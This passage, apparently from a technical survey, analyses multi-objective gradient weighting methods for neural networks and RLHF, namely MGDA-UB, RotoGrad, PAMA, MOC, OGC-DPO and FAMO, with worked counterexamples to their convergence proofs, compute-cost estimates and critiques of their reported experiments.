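
### Training times and accuracy in 2018

Sener and Koltun compared MGDA-UB with exact MGDA on two image problems, using one Titan Xp GPU. The first, scene understanding, has three tasks on street photographs: labelling each pixel by category, separating individual objects and estimating depth. The second uses CelebA, a set of 200,000 photographs of faces, and treats predicting each of 40 attributes as a separate task.

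| Problem | Measure | Exact MGDA | MGDA-UB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene understanding | Training time (hours) | 38.6 | 23.3 |
| | Segmentation score (%, higher is better) | 66.13 | 66.63 |
| | Instance error (pixels) | 10.28 | 10.25 |
| | Disparity error (pixels) | 2.59 | 2.54 |
| CelebA | Training time (hours) | 429.9 | 16.1 |
| | Average error (%) | 8.33 | 8.25 |

On CelebA, exact MGDA took 26.7 times as long as MGDA-UB, close to the factor of 27 that the operation count predicts for 40 objectives on shared data. The two agree because the CelebA heads are single linear layers, so nearly all the computation is in the encoder. For the three scene-understanding objectives, the count predicts 2.33, but the measured ratio was 1.66. The heads there are much larger, and exact MGDA doesn't have to repeat their backward passes. If the heads took about half the time of an ordinary step, that would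 account for the difference.

MGDA-UB was also slightly more accurate on every measure, which is odd for an approximation. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers asked how the approximation could act as regularisation. Sener and Koltun suggest that noise from small batches disturbs the weights less when the gradients have fewer entries. They put the size of $Z$ for a batch "in the thousands", compared with millions of parameters. But in the CelebA experiment, a batch had 256 photographs and each head took 2,048 inputs, so $Z$ had about half a million entries. The differences in accuracy may be due to chance, since they are small and the paper doesn't report the spread over repeated runs.

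### An encoder that stretches one direction

Sener and Koltun prove a theorem to justify using the bound. It assumes that $J$ has full rank, which here means that small changes to the parameters can move each entry of $Z$ independently. Under this assumption, if $w$ is the solution of MGDA-UB, then either $\sum_i w_i g_i = 0$ and the point is Pareto stationary, or $\sum_i w_i g_i$ is a direction that improves every objective.

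The statement about stationary points is correct. If $\sum_i w_i q_i = 0$, then $J^\top \sum_i w_i q_i = 0$. The converse holds when $J$ has full rank, so in that case the gradients with respect to $Z$ and $\theta$ give the same Pareto stationary points.

The claim that every objective improves doesn't follow. Write $q_w = \sum_i w_i q_i$. The update is $d = J^\top q_w$, and objective $i$ improves when

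$$g_i^\top d = q_i^\top J J^\top q_w > 0 .$$

Solving the min-norm problem guarantees only that $q_i^\top q_w \ge 0$. The proof treats this as equivalent to $q_i^\top JJ^\top q_w \ge 0$ because $JJ^\top$ is positive definite. But positive definiteness means only that $v^\top JJ^\top v > 0$ for any nonzero $v$. When $q_i$ and $q_w$ differ, $q_i^\top JJ^\top q_w$ can be negative even if $q_i^\top q_w$ is positive.

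For example, an encoder with parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ that produces the representation $Z = (2\theta_1, \theta_2)$ has a full-rank Jacobian. If the gradients with respect to $Z$ are $q_1 = (1, 0)$ and $q_2 = (-3, 1)$, the same numbers as in the earlier example, MGDA-UB gives them weights of $13/17$ and $4/17$.

The parameter gradients, however, are $g_1 = (2, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-6, 1)$. With these weights, the update is $(2/17, 4/17)$. Its inner product is $4/17$ with $g_1$ but $-8/17$ with $g_2$, so objective 2 gets worse. Exact MGDA would choose weights of $49/65$ and $16/65$, and its update would have an inner product of $4/65$ with each gradient.

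The weight on objective 1 is 0.765 with the bound and 0.754 without it. When two gradients are nearly opposite, that small difference is enough to determine whether both objectives improve. In this example, any stretch above about 15% harms one of the objectives. The two sets of weights would be identical if the encoder stretched every direction equally, but ordinary training does not ensure this.

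Every nonzero MGDA-UB update still improves at least one objective, because it lowers the weighted loss. Scalarisation with positive weights has the same property. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) shows that MGDA-UB can converge to any point where some weighted average of the $q_i$ is zero. If $J$ is non-singular, these points include every stationary point of the unweighted sum of the losses.

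### Other rules that use the same gradients

Any rule that computes its weights from a Gram matrix can use the $q_i$ instead of the $g_i$, and Chen and colleagues list two that do in their survey. IMTL-G, from work on "impartial" multi-task learning, scales each gradient to length 1 and chooses the direction with equal projections onto all of them. Aligned-MTL uses the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the Gram matrix to make the combined gradients more stable. But the argument for MGDA-UB relies on bounding a length that the rule minimises, which doesn't justify the substitution for a rule that compares angles or projections.

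*Robust Analysis of Multi-Task Learning Efficiency* (2024) tests the substitution with eight algorithms on MetaGraspNet, a robot-grasping dataset. Only MGDA and Aligned-MTL improved on every measure when they used gradients with respect to the representation. These are also the two methods whose original papers used an upper bound to argue for the substitution. IMTL, GradVac (an extension of PCGrad) and RGW all did significantly worse.

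Random gradient weighting (RGW) draws its weights at random, independently of the gradients, and a given set of weights produces the same encoder update whether applied at $Z$ or at the parameters. Its drop in performance may therefore come from variation between runs or from the implementation, and either could also have affected the other seven algorithms.

*RotoGrad* (Javaloy and Valera, 2021) changes the representation as well as the weights. At each step, it scales the $q_i$ to a common length, which is an average of their original lengths with more weight on objectives whose gradients have shrunk least since training began. It also gives each objective a rotation matrix $R_i$, so that head $i$ receives $R_i z$ instead of the encoder's output $z$ for an example. RotoGrad trains the rotations to make the gradients point in similar directions when they arrive back at $z$, rather than to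 reduce the losses. This reduces conflict in later steps. Javaloy and Valera say that the rotations' learning rate has to decrease faster than the network's to guarantee convergence.

For a representation with $D$ entries per example, RotoGrad's rotations take on the order of $KD^3$ operations and add $KD(D-1)/2$ parameters. With four objectives and $D = 4{,}096$, typical of a seven-billion-parameter language model, they add only 34 million parameters. But RotoGrad needs a separate head for each objective, and a language model has to satisfy all its objectives with a single response. Four rotations before the output layer would give four different models, so only RotoGrad's scaling of the gradients would apply directly.

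### What the representation would be in a language model

In a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for language models, objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness share every layer, including the output layer, which converts each token's vector into probabilities for the next token. The objectives have no heads of their own and differ only in their losses.

The closest match for $Z$ is the set of final hidden states, the vectors that go into the output layer. Computing each $q_i$ then takes a backward pass through the output layer alone. For a model with seven billion parameters, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the output layer has 131 million weights. Each objective after the first adds about 0.6% to the arithmetic of an ordinary step, so eight objectives add about 4%. Exact gradients on shared data would add 467%. The bound doesn't cover the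 output layer's weights, because they come after $Z$, but they can train on the same weighted loss.

$Z$ grows with the number of tokens in the batch, while the number of parameters stays fixed. For this model, the sizes compare as follows.

| Tokens in the batch | Entries in $Z$ | Relative to the parameter count | One $q_i$ at two bytes per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 41 million | 0.6% | 0.08 GB |
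| 100,000 | 410 million | 5.9% | 0.8 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 4.1 billion | 59% | 8.2 GB |
| 4,000,000 | 16.4 billion | 234% | 33 GB |

$J$ has as many rows as columns at about 1.7 million tokens. Above that, it has more rows than columns and cannot have the full rank that the theorem assumes. LoRA may train only tens of millions of parameters, so 10,000 tokens can be enough to violate the assumption.

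Repeated text can also prevent $J$ from having full row rank. In DPO, both responses in a pair follow the same prompt, so the same hidden state predicts the first token of each. If the program processes the two responses as separate sequences, that hidden state appears twice in $Z$, and $J$ has identical rows. Merging the duplicates would fix this, but not the shortage of parameters.

Memory is less of a concern than the table suggests, because an inner product of two $q_i$ is a sum over tokens. Each GPU can compute a $K$ by $K$ matrix of inner products for its own tokens, and the GPUs then only have to sum these matrices, not a separate gradient for each objective. The matrices also add up across micro-batches, unlike those for parameter gradients. But the backward pass through the rest of the model can't start until the weights for the whole batch are known. With gradient accumulation,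 training must either rerun every micro-batch's forward pass, which adds a third to the arithmetic, or use different weights for each micro-batch.

### Separate data and shared rollouts

The property that makes the inner products easy to add up also limits what they can detect. Parameter gradients combine the effects of all tokens on the same weights, so training on one example can conflict with training on another. In $Z$, each token has its own entries. If objectives have separate data, every entry of $Z$ belongs to a single objective, and

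$$q_i^\top q_j = 0 \quad \text{for all } i \ne j .$$

Representation gradients therefore never conflict when the objectives use separate data, even if the parameter gradients conflict strongly. PCGrad would have nothing to project, and MGDA-UB would weight each objective in proportion to $1/\|q_i\|^2$, which favours objectives with small gradients.

This rules out the method for multilingual fine-tuning where each language has its own examples. Hoang and colleagues compare parameter gradients, which lets them find that conflicts between languages are concentrated in a few layers. GAPO's last-layer gradients are also parameter gradients, summed over tokens, so they can be used to detect conflicts between separate datasets, but only conflicts in that layer.

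In RLHF, objectives usually share their rollouts, so the inner products aren't automatically zero. But the gradients still have a very simple form. At token $t$, PPO multiplies the advantage $A_{i,t}$ by a probability ratio that is the same for all objectives. Let $v_t$ be the gradient of that ratio with respect to the final hidden state. Leaving out tokens where PPO's clipping removes the gradient, and any constant from averaging,

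$$q_{i,t} = -A_{i,t}\, v_t , \qquad q_i^\top q_j = \sum_t A_{i,t}\, A_{j,t}\, \|v_t\|^2 .$$

At each token, every objective's gradient is the same vector scaled by that objective's advantage. Computing the Gram matrix therefore requires only the advantages and the length of that vector at each token, so one backward pass through the output layer is enough for any number of objectives. *One Model for All* (2026) and PAMA omit the vector lengths and choose the weights from the advantages alone.

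### The MGDA-UB baseline in the PAMA experiments

He and Maghsudi compare PAMA with fixed-weight scalarisation and with a baseline they call MGDA-UB. They train GPT-2, with 125 million parameters, to write film reviews that are both positive and long, and LLaMA-2 7B to give responses that are both harmless and long. The table shows average rewards on test prompts, where higher is better.

| Model | Reward | MGDA-UB baseline | Fixed weights | PAMA |
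|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Sentiment | 1.47 | 1.62 | 2.32 |
| | Length | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.42 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Harmlessness | −0.28 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| | Length | 9.08 | 5.35 | 3.14 |

On GPT-2, the MGDA-UB baseline did slightly worse than fixed weights on both rewards. On GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained with rewards for humour and length, both of the baseline's rewards fell during training. On LLaMA-2, PAMA has the highest harmlessness reward but the lowest length reward, and MGDA-UB has the reverse. No method beats another on both. These results are more mixed than He and Maghsudi's description, which credits PAMA with strong performance on both rewards. The GPT-2 training curves average eight random seeds, but the runs on the two larger models used only one each.

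These results don't show how well Sener and Koltun's method works on language models. In their appendix, He and Maghsudi derive the baseline's weights from a min-norm problem on PPO advantages, without using gradients with respect to hidden states. PAMA solves the same kind of problem, but sets negative advantages to zero first. Both methods use advantages, so the large gap between them on GPT-2 can't come from a choice between hidden states and advantages.

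## Choosing weights from advantages in reinforcement learning

PAMA and MOC (multi-objective control, from *One Model for All*) choose the weights for shared rollouts from the advantages, before any backward pass begins.

### The same score vectors for every objective

Let $s_t$ be the gradient of the log-probability of token $t$ with respect to the model's parameters. This is the token's score vector, and a small step along it makes the token more likely. At the first update after generation, over $n$ tokens, the gradient of objective $i$ and the Gram matrix are

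$$g_i = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_t A_{i,t}\, s_t , \qquad M_{ij} = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_t \sum_u A_{i,t}\, A_{j,u}\, s_t^\top s_u .$$

All objectives share the same score vectors $s_t$, but each has its own advantages $A_{i,t}$. In later updates on the same rollouts, PPO multiplies each $s_t$ by the token's probability ratio. Its clipping also removes a token's gradient once the token's probability has moved far enough in the direction set by the sign of its advantage, so a token can be clipped for one objective and not another. Setting $A_{i,t}$ to zero wherever token $t$ is clipped for objective $i$ keeps the formula exact.

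The advantages take little compute, but the inner products $s_t^\top s_u$ take much more because a batch of 100,000 tokens has $10^{10}$ of them. Running $K$ backward passes avoids computing these pairwise products by summing the score vectors for each objective first.

GRPO typically gives every token in a response the same advantage (*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, 2026). Each response therefore contributes the same vector to all $K$ gradients, scaled by its advantage for each objective. A program could compute that vector with one backward pass per response, then add the scaled copies to $K$ buffers. This would give all $K$ gradients exactly, with roughly as much arithmetic as a single backward pass over the batch.

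The shortcut still needs memory for $K$ gradients. With seven billion parameters, four objectives and the same device speeds as before, updating the buffers takes about 0.06 seconds per response. The backward pass takes 0.07 seconds for 1,000 tokens and 0.7 seconds for 10,000, so the shortcut suits long responses. It stops being exact when clipping affects only some of the objectives, and it doesn't apply to PPO with a critic, where advantages vary from token to token.

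A program that merges the advantages before the backward pass needs only one such pass. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes the standard approach with GRPO, which adds the rewards with fixed weights and then normalises the total within the group of responses to the same prompt. According to *SAW* (2026), this can give different combinations of rewards the same advantage, which a method called GDPO avoids by normalising each reward before adding them.

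For example, suppose four responses earn the reward pairs $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$. GRPO gives an advantage of 0.58 to each response with a nonzero reward. GDPO gives 0.73 to the response with the rarer reward and 0.42 to the other two. *SAW* also changes the weights during training, because some rewards level off before others. In its test of GRPO on tool use, the reward for correctness leveled off quickly while the reward for format was still changing. These methods rescale rewards without solving a min-norm problem.

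### PAMA and the smallest advantage

He and Maghsudi build PAMA on a variant of PPO that they call Noon PPO, for "no negative". It replaces every negative advantage with zero, so training raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages but never directly lowers the probability of tokens with negative ones. They argue that removing negative advantages makes training more stable, and their convergence proof relies on this change.

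Noon PPO also changes which policies count as balanced. Suppose a prompt has three equally likely answers, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 under the first objective and 2, 1 and 0 under the second. The advantages are $(-1, 0, 1)$ and $(1, 0, -1)$. With equal weights, the ordinary gradients cancel, as they should when one objective can gain only at the other's expense. Under Noon PPO, each objective's gradient raises only the probability of its highest-reward answer, so the equally weighted step makes the first and third answers more likely and the second, which is the compromise, less likely.

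To find the weights, He and Maghsudi bound the quantity that MGDA minimises. They leave out the average over tokens, so their derivation describes a single token with score vector $s$:

$$\Big\| \sum_i w_i g_i \Big\|^2 \le \Big( \sum_i w_i A_i \Big)^2 \|s\|^2 .$$

The PAMA paper cites the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, although for one token the two sides are equal. The factor $\|s\|^2$ doesn't depend on the weights, so PAMA minimises $(\sum_i w_i A_i)^2$, with weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. The weighted average can take any value between the smallest and the largest advantage, and the best choice is the value in that range closest to zero.

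When no advantage is negative, the combined advantage is the smallest of them. Advantages of 2.0 and 0.5 combine to 0.5, with all the weight on objective 2, and advantages of 2.0 and 0 combine to 0. Noon PPO sets negative advantages to zero before combining them, so a token with a large positive advantage for objective 1 has no effect if its advantage for objective 2 is even slightly negative. If each objective gave positive advantages to half of the tokens, independently of the others, a quarter of the tokens would have an effect with two objectives, and about one in a thousand with ten.

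A batch contains many tokens, but the closed-form solution takes only one number per objective. PAMA's published algorithm computes the advantages for a mini-batch of responses, solves for the weights and updates the policy. It doesn't specify whether to solve for the weights separately for each token, for each response or once for the whole batch.

Suppose objective 1 has advantages of 2 and 0 on two tokens, and objective 2 has advantages of 0.5 and 1. The table shows how the combined advantage differs under three readings of the algorithm.

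| How PAMA sets the weights | Weights on objectives 1 and 2 | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately for each token | (0, 1), then (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Once, from average advantages | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Once, from the full lists of advantages | (1/13, 12/13) | 0.62 | 0.92 |

If the weights are chosen separately for each token, the update is no longer a weighted sum of the $K$ gradients. If they are computed from average advantages, each step trains only on the objective with the smallest average. Computing them from the full lists of advantages comes closest to MGDA, but requires a min-norm solver instead of the closed form.

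### Testing the bound on two tokens

For many tokens, let $a_t = \sum_i w_i A_{i,t}$ be the combined advantage of token $t$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\Big\| \sum_t a_t s_t \Big\|^2 \le \Big( \sum_t a_t^2 \Big) \Big( \sum_t \|s_t\|^2 \Big) .$$

Minimising the right-hand side is a min-norm problem in which lists of advantages replace gradients. It would give the same weights as MGDA if all the score vectors were perpendicular to each other and equally long.

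Tokens' score vectors differ widely in length. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to the model's raw output for that token as $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. A token that the model was almost certain to choose therefore has a very short score vector. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) measured gradients over all the parameters and found their length roughly proportional to $1 - p$. In *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026), the gradient from tokens with a probability below 0.2 was about four times as long as the full gradient, and the gradient from tokens above 0.8 was half as long as the full gradient.

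Two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 should have score vectors whose lengths are in a ratio of about 1 to 3, for example $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$. If objective 1 gives an advantage of 1 to the first token only, and objective 2 gives an advantage of 1 to the second only, their gradients equal the two score vectors up to a common factor.

MGDA gives objective 1 a weight of 0.9 and objective 2 a weight of 0.1. Its direction is $(0.9, 0.3)$, which has an inner product of 0.9 with each gradient, so both objectives improve equally fast. The advantages are symmetric, so weights computed from them alone are 0.5 each. The direction is then $(0.5, 1.5)$, with inner products of 0.5 and 4.5, so objective 2 improves nine times as fast as objective 1.

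The bound is valid here, but it ranks the two choices in the wrong order.

| Weights | Squared length of the update | Value of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 (MGDA) | 0.9 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (advantages) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The result is even worse if PAMA sets weights per token. At each token, one of the two objectives has an advantage of zero, so both combined advantages are zero and the model doesn't change, even though the two gradients don't conflict.

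The angle between the score vectors matters as well as their lengths. If the score vectors are instead $(1, 0)$ and $(-3, 1)$, the gradients from the first worked example, the same advantages again give equal weights, but the direction is now $(-1, 0.5)$, which makes objective 1 worse. Score vectors can be nearly opposite when two tokens are alternatives for the same position, because raising the probability of one token lowers the others. The advantages contain no information about this angle. After Noon PPO, two lists of advantages can't have a negative inner product, so this measure would never show a conflict between objectives.

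### What the convergence theorem assumes

He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point. In the proof, they write the derivative of the policy with respect to the parameters as a matrix with a single column, which treats the policy as one probability. A real policy assigns a probability to every token in the batch, and each probability has its own column.

The single column removes the difficulty that the theorem needs to address, because every objective's gradient is then a multiple of the same vector, and after Noon PPO all the multiples have the same sign. The gradients never conflict, so any choice of weights gives a direction that harms no objective. With several tokens, the inner products between columns can reverse the sign of the result, so the step fails, as it does in Sener and Koltun's proof for MGDA-UB.

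Another step of the proof fails even for a single token. This step gives a lower bound on each objective's improvement, proportional to the difference between the objective's advantage and the combined value. The difference is zero for the objective with the smallest advantage, so the bound guarantees only that this objective doesn't get worse. That isn't enough to show that the updates shrink to zero, which the rest of the proof requires. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for training on ordinary batches, though the method could still work well in practice.

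### What the PAMA experiments compared

PAMA's MGDA-UB baseline uses the same bound but keeps negative advantages. If both methods set weights per token, they differ only on tokens with negative advantages under every objective. The baseline lowers the probability of those tokens, while PAMA makes no update on them. PAMA's large lead on GPT-2 would then come from that difference rather than from how it balances the objectives.

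The length reward equals the number of characters in a response divided by 140. For GPT-2, He and Maghsudi cap it at 1.5, so PAMA's average of 1.42 was close to the maximum. For LLaMA-2, the average rewards correspond to about 440 characters for PAMA, 750 for fixed weights and 1,270 for the baseline.

He and Maghsudi trained a seven-billion-parameter model on one A6000 GPU with 48 GB of memory, storing the model in 8-bit numbers and training it with LoRA. They present this as evidence of PAMA's efficiency, but LoRA would have kept separate gradients small too, so the result doesn't show that the advantage rule was necessary.

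### MOC: two terms and a preference in the prompt

MOC trains one model to follow different trade-offs between objectives. A preference vector $(p_1, \dots, p_K)$, with non-negative entries that sum to 1, gives the desired importance of each objective. MOC samples different vectors during training and writes their entries at the start of the prompt, so a user can later choose a trade-off without retraining.

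Instead of balancing $K$ objectives directly, MOC balances two terms:

- the sum of the $K$ PPO objectives, weighted by the preferences
- a penalty when the average rewards differ from the preference vector by a mean squared error of more than 0.1.

To make rewards and preferences comparable, the program subtracts each reward's running mean, divides by twice its standard deviation and adds 1. Let $r_k$ be the normalised reward for objective $k$. When the penalty is active, the two terms contribute

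$$b_1 = \sum_k p_k A_k , \qquad b_2 = \sum_k (p_k - r_k) A_k .$$

MOC chooses non-negative weights $c_1$ and $c_2$ that sum to 1 and minimise $(c_1 b_1 + c_2 b_2)^2$. Unlike PAMA's algorithm, MOC's algorithm specifies a separate pair of weights for each response in the mini-batch. The justification is again a Cauchy-Schwarz bound that leaves out the score vectors, so the two-token example applies to MOC too.

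*One Model for All* motivates the bound by saying that the exact problem needs $K + 1$ backward passes. Two would be enough, because both terms are weighted sums of the same PPO losses, and the program can compute each sum before its backward pass. By the operation count, exact weights would make the policy update 1.67 times as long for any number of objectives, if the activations stay in memory. In an RLHF step where the update takes 40% of the time, the whole step would take 27% longer.

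Oddly, the rule as written can also make no update for a response that does well on every objective. An above-average reward normalises to more than 1, while no preference exceeds 1. Suppose a response has above-average rewards and positive advantages on every objective, with one advantage per objective for the whole response. Then $b_1$ is positive and $b_2$ is negative, and the best weights make them cancel. For example, with preferences $(0.8, 0.2)$, normalised rewards of 1.2 and advantages of 1, the terms are 1 and $-1.4$, and weights of 7/12 and 5/12 combine them to zero. When the penalty is inactive, $b_2$ is zero, so the rule puts all the weight on it and again makes no update.

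Under its rule as written, MOC never reinforces a response that is good on every objective. But the trained models do respond to the preferences they are given, so the code may differ from the written rule, or advantages may vary within a response in a way that keeps them from cancelling exactly.

The main experiments train Llama-2 7B on prompts from the Helpful Assistant dataset, with reward models for helpfulness and either humour or harmlessness. One baseline trains a separate model for each fixed set of reward weights. Another, Rewarded Soups, trains one model per reward and averages their parameters. The last, RiC (rewards in context), uses supervised fine-tuning with target rewards in the prompt. The table gives the hypervolume, the area of reward space, measured from a fixed reference point, that at least one tested setting matches or exceeds on both rewards.

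| Method | Preference settings | Humour and helpfulness | Harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 11 | 14.18 | 10.22 |
| RiC | 11 | 6.69 | 9.26 |
| Fixed-weight scalarisation | 5 | 6.77 | 9.05 |
| Rewarded Soups | 11 | 6.10 | 8.91 |

MOC has the highest hypervolume on both pairs of rewards, with a much larger lead on the first. The comparison is somewhat biased towards MOC over fixed-weight scalarisation because MOC was tested at more settings, which can increase the hypervolume but never reduce it. On three rewards, MOC reached 50.3 and RiC 27.6.

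*One Model for All* also uses Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to check whether the rewards follow the order of the preferences. MOC and fixed-weight scalarisation both scored 1.00 on both pairs of rewards. MOC's p-values were smaller because it was tested at eleven settings and scalarisation at only five. With three rewards, MOC's average correlation fell to 0.66, compared with 0.33 for RiC.

An ablation on Qwen2.5-7B tested the two terms. The full method had a hypervolume of 10.9 and a correlation of 0.96. These fell to 6.3 and 0.56 without the penalty, and they fell to 1.9 and 0.02 without the weighted PPO objectives. Both terms help, but no version kept both and fixed $c_1$ and $c_2$, so the experiment doesn't show whether choosing the weights from advantages works better than keeping them constant.

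The training used an 8-bit model with LoRA and ran on one A6000, as PAMA's did. *One Model for All* describes its computational requirements as comparable to those of single-objective RLHF. This is plausible for the policy update, which has one backward pass, but the paper gives no timings.

### OGC-DPO: one gradient for each pair of responses

DPO has a similar factorisation. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide which preference labels to collect. Its method, OGC-DPO (objective-conditioned gradient coverage), treats each combination of a response pair and an objective as a separate question for an annotator.

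For a pair $z$, let $u(z)$ be the probability of preferring the first response that the policy implies under DPO. The label $Y_k(z)$ is 1 if objective $k$ prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the DPO loss is then

$$g_k(z) = \big(u(z) - Y_k(z)\big)\, h(z) ,$$

where $h(z)$ is the same vector for every objective. One backward pass gives $h(z)$, and each objective only multiplies it by a different number.

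OGC-DPO needs these gradients before the labels are available, so it trains a small model per objective to predict the labels. It favours questions where the prediction differs most from the policy's current preference and where $h(z)$ points in a direction that the objective's earlier labels haven't covered. To save memory, it compresses each $h(z)$ to 4,096 numbers with a random projection.

In this selection step, the number of forward passes grows with the number of objectives, but the number of backward passes doesn't. Vu and colleagues count $K + 1$ forward passes per pair for the prediction models. With five objectives and prediction models the size of the policy, these forward passes take $12P$ operations per token, twice the $6P$ of an ordinary forward and backward pass.

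Policy training still computes a separate gradient for each objective and combines them with a variant of CAGrad. Each step draws eight pairs per objective from the labels collected for that objective. The pairs generally differ between objectives, so their vectors $h(z)$ do too, and the shared direction offers no saving. But because the objectives use separate data, computing their gradients separately takes extra memory but no extra arithmetic.

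The factorisation would save more computation where objectives share pairs, as many do in the MGDA-Decoupled experiments. A program could process one pair at a time and add $h(z)$ to four buffers, using a different multiplier for each. For pairs that appear in all four datasets, this would take $8Pn$ operations, the same as an ordinary DPO step, instead of the $20Pn$ needed when the objectives share only the forward passes.

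OGC-DPO had a higher average reward than random selection in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. With Qwen3.5-9B, it scored 10.72 against 9.37 on PKU-SafeRLHF, but only 80.01 against 79.69 on UltraFeedback. All the selection methods used the same CAGrad variant, so these results don't show whether separate gradients improve training.

In one ablation, Vu and colleagues excluded pairs on which the objectives disagreed, and average reward fell in all nine cases. PAMA with per-token weights discards similar information, because it ignores every token that any objective disfavours. Choosing labels for DPO differs from weighting tokens in PPO, but the result is a reason to test this version of PAMA against one that keeps those tokens.

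## Choosing weights from losses alone: FAMO and its relatives

Supervised training has no advantage estimates, but every forward pass already produces $K$ losses. FAMO (fast adaptive multitask optimisation) sets its weights according to how much each loss falls after an update.

### Equal relative improvement

MGDA lowers every loss by the same absolute amount where it can, so one loss in small units holds back the rest. In *FAMO*, Liu and colleagues measure relative improvement instead:

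$$r_i = \frac{L_i(\theta) - L_i(\theta - \eta d)}{L_i(\theta)} .$$

They look for the direction $d$ whose smallest $r_i$ is as large as possible. For a small step, $r_i \approx \eta\, \tilde g_i^\top d$, where $\tilde g_i = g_i / L_i$ is the gradient of $\log L_i$. A penalty on the length of $d$ stops the solution from growing without limit:

$$\max_d\ \min_i\ \tilde g_i^\top d - \tfrac{1}{2}\|d\|^2 .$$

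The smallest of $K$ numbers is also their smallest weighted average, so the inner minimum can run over weights $z_i \ge 0$ that sum to 1. The expression is concave in $d$ and linear in $z$, which allows the maximum and the minimum to change places. For fixed $z$, the best direction is $d = \sum_i z_i \tilde g_i$, and its value is half its squared length. What remains is

$$\min_z\ \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\| \sum_i z_i \tilde g_i \Big\|^2 ,$$

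which is MGDA's min-norm problem applied to the logarithms of the losses. If all the weights in the solution are positive, every loss falls by the same percentage. MGDA-Decoupled gets its weights from the same problem. FAMO's exact direction also applies them to the rescaled gradients, so to first order no objective gets worse.

### Loss changes in place of the Gram matrix

An exact solution would need the Gram matrix $\tilde M$ of the rescaled gradients. FAMO instead moves the weights by a single gradient-descent step each time it updates the model. The derivative of the min-norm objective with respect to $z_i$ is

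$$(\tilde M z)_i = \tilde g_i^\top d ,$$

and this is also the rate at which $\log L_i$ falls along $d$. After the model has moved,

$$\log L_i(\theta) - \log L_i(\theta - \eta d) \approx \eta\, (\tilde M z)_i .$$

The $K$ losses before and after the update therefore give the product of the matrix and the weights, so there is no need to compute the matrix itself.

PCGrad needs individual entries of the matrix, so it can't use this shortcut. Liu and colleagues derive similar approximations for CAGrad and Nash-MTL, but each takes three forward and backward passes, and the program has to restore the old parameters afterwards. The three passes take $18Pn$ operations, compared with $(2 + 4K)Pn$ for exact gradients on shared data, so the approximation saves arithmetic only with more than four objectives.

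FAMO keeps one unconstrained number $\xi_i$ per objective, starting at zero. A training step runs as follows:

1. A softmax turns these numbers into positive weights that sum to 1: $z_i = e^{\xi_i} / \sum_j e^{\xi_j}$.
2. The program divides each $z_i$ by its loss and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives the weights $w_i$ on the original losses. Without this renormalisation, a loss near zero would cause an enormous step.
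3. One backward pass from the weighted loss gives the gradient, and the optimiser updates the model.
4. The program measures the losses again on the same batch and computes $\Delta_i$, the drop in $\log L_i$.
5. It updates the numbers behind the weights, with step size $\kappa$ and decay $\gamma$:

$$\xi_i \leftarrow \xi_i - \kappa \Big[ z_i \Big( \Delta_i - \sum_j z_j \Delta_j \Big) + \gamma\, \xi_i \Big] .$$

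An objective loses weight if its log loss fell by more than the weighted average and gains weight if it fell by less. The decay pulls all the $\xi_i$ back towards zero, so recent changes count for more than old ones. The paper's pseudocode uses Adam for this update, with a step size of 0.025.

For example, suppose the gradients are again $(1, 0)$ and $(-3, 1)$, the losses are 1 and 3, and the learning rate is 0.1. Both $z_i$ start at 0.5. Dividing them by the losses and renormalising gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the direction is $(0, 0.25)$. To first order, the first loss stays at 1 and the second falls from 3 to 2.975. The drops in log loss are 0 and 0.0084, and their average is 0.0042, so the two bracketed terms are $-0.0021$ and $0.0021$. Adam's first step depends only on the signs of these terms and moves the $\xi_i$ to 0.025 and $-0.025$. The table shows the following steps if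 the gradients stay the same. Its last two columns give $\tilde g_i^\top d$, the relative rate of improvement.

| | $z$ | $w$ | Direction | Objective 1 | Objective 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.750, 0.250 | (0, 0.250) | 0 | 0.083 |
| Second step | 0.512, 0.488 | 0.758, 0.242 | (0.031, 0.242) | 0.031 | 0.050 |
| Exact solution | 0.514, 0.486 | 0.760, 0.240 | (0.040, 0.240) | 0.040 | 0.040 |

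One update closes most of the gap. Adam's momentum then overshoots, and on the third step objective 1 improves faster than objective 2.

### What the second measurement costs

The losses before and after an update have to be measured on the same batch. If losses vary by 2% from batch to batch and an update lowers them by 0.1%, a comparison across batches is mostly noise. Measuring the new losses therefore takes another forward pass on the original batch.

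The paper's pseudocode leaves this pass out. Its `update` function takes the losses from before and after the step as inputs, which the calling program must supply. *feat(scalarization): Add FAMO* (ppraneth, 2026) contributes an implementation to TorchJD, a library for multi-objective training. This implementation makes the pass explicit by having the user recompute the losses on the same batch after the model's step. A reviewer of the contribution compared the pseudocode with the official code and found them the same except for the default decay, which is 0.001 in one and 0.00001 in the other.

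The extra pass takes $2Pn$ operations on top of the usual $6Pn$. FAMO's total does not grow with the number of objectives, but it is about 1.33 times that of scalarisation, or 1.25 times with full activation recomputation. On shared data, FAMO needs fewer operations than computing exact gradients, even with only two objectives.

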